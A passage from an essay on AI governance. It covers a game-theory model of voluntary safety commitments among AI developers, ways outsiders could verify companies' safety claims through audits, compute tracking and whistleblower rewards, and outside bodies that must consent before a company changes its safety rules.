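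Han and colleagues then let developers promise to be safe before the race. The promise takes effect only if both developers make it. Some developers keep the promise, some make it and cheat, and others openly refuse. Some who keep it also punish cheats, which slows the cheats down but can slow the punishers too. In another version, an outside institution does the punishing. Developers sometimes copy more successful ones, so the more successful strategies spread through a population of 100.

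Punishing every unsafe developer works badly when the risk is low and punishment takes little from the punisher but a lot from the target. It makes developers safe even though, in the model, they would create more value by going faster. Voluntary commitments avoid this because developers who openly refuse to promise safety can take risks without being punished. At intermediate levels of risk, commitments also produce more safety than punishment alone for most strengths of punishment. A developer that wants a safe partner has to promise safety itself and then faces punishment if it cheats, though some cheats survive when punishment is inefficient.

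Commitments therefore have the greatest advantage when regulators do not know how dangerous a technology is. If regulators knew the risk was in the middle range and could punish unsafe developers effectively, they would have less reason to let anyone opt out.

In the model, a disaster wipes out the reckless developer's gains but does not hurt the public or the other developer, which leaves out the harm that matters most in safety regulation. A 20% chance of disaster may be worth risking for two companies but terrible for everyone else. If one unsafe model could kill thousands of people, letting a company refuse to promise would leave the most dangerous developer free of sanctions. The results support voluntary commitments for risks that developers mostly bear themselves, but not as a substitute for laws against catastrophic risks.

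### What outsiders need to check

Better detection reduces the penalty needed to make a promise binding. If outsiders detected an early release 80% of the time instead of 50%, a penalty above $2.5 billion would be enough. A release is fairly easy to notice, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether auditors had tested the same model that customers received.

Brundage sets a demanding standard for showing that an AI developer is harmless. Outsiders should have an accurate account of its work and high confidence that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal a dangerous model, and that it has no plans to harm others. Brundage thought in 2024 that all testing before release had fallen far short of this standard.

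Auditors and embedded evaluators can already check some of this by reading test records, comparing them with published reports and seeing whether a company followed its own procedures. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could confirm a claim without publishing the evidence behind it, and that two organisations could share information in small steps as each showed it could be trusted.

Checking that something does not exist is much harder. An auditor can examine every model a company shows it and still miss one the company trained elsewhere. Brundage therefore wants governments to track the large amounts of computing power that advanced models require. Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about states, but warn that ruling out secret data centres could require intrusive monitoring. In February 2026, they described the technology for verifying what an AI system can or will do as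 relatively undeveloped. Failing to make a model do something dangerous does not prove that nobody else could.

Employees may notice false claims that inspectors miss, so Brundage proposes an international system that would pay people for reporting them. An employee might report, for example, that a company chose a harmless model to show its auditors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already rewards people who report financial fraud. The system would need safeguards against false reports, leaks of dangerous technology and people who create violations in order to report them. If it worked well, it might pay few rewards, because companies that expected to be reported would make fewer false claims.

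Brundage also recommends public trials of verification methods. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether they could verify limits on underground tests. An AI company could hide a training run in its own data centre and let independent researchers try to detect it. The results would show how often such a breach would go unnoticed, so officials would not have to guess the chance of detection when setting a penalty.

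### The risk of locking in bad rules

A promise that a company cannot easily change may force it to follow a bad rule. Anthropic found the tests in its first safety policy less conclusive than it had hoped, and a company permanently bound to such tests might delay harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Patell and Guest raise a more serious version of this objection, that a method for permanently fixing how AI systems behave could preserve good principles but could also be used to preserve malicious ones.

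The company could promise to change the rule only with the consent of an outside body, which is a middle option between a permanent rule and one that the company can rewrite alone. If new research showed that a test was useless, the company would present the evidence, and the body could approve a better test. The company could remain free to make the rule stricter by itself, since the main danger is that it will relax the rule when a release becomes profitable.

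Most existing arrangements do not require this kind of consent. SB 53 lets a company explain a change after making it. Anthropic's trust depends partly on founders and shareholders who might profit from abolishing it. OpenAI has to notify an attorney general before making some changes, which at least gives someone outside the company a chance to object.

An outside body can also make mistakes. It might refuse every change because it would be blamed for a disaster but not for blocking a useful product. Or it might come to depend on the company and approve whatever the company wanted. AI Lab Watch criticizes Anthropic's trust but accepts that someone may need power over the trustees in case they act illegitimately. The same applies to any body that can veto changes to a safety promise. Its members could serve fixed terms, publish their reasons and answer to a court. The company could pay their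 fees in advance and have no power to dismiss them.

Emergencies need a separate rule. If a company discovered that a promised safeguard was dangerous, waiting months for the outside body's consent could cause harm. The agreement could let the company suspend that safeguard immediately, provided it also stopped releasing the models concerned until the outside body had decided. The company would then have no commercial reason to invent an emergency.
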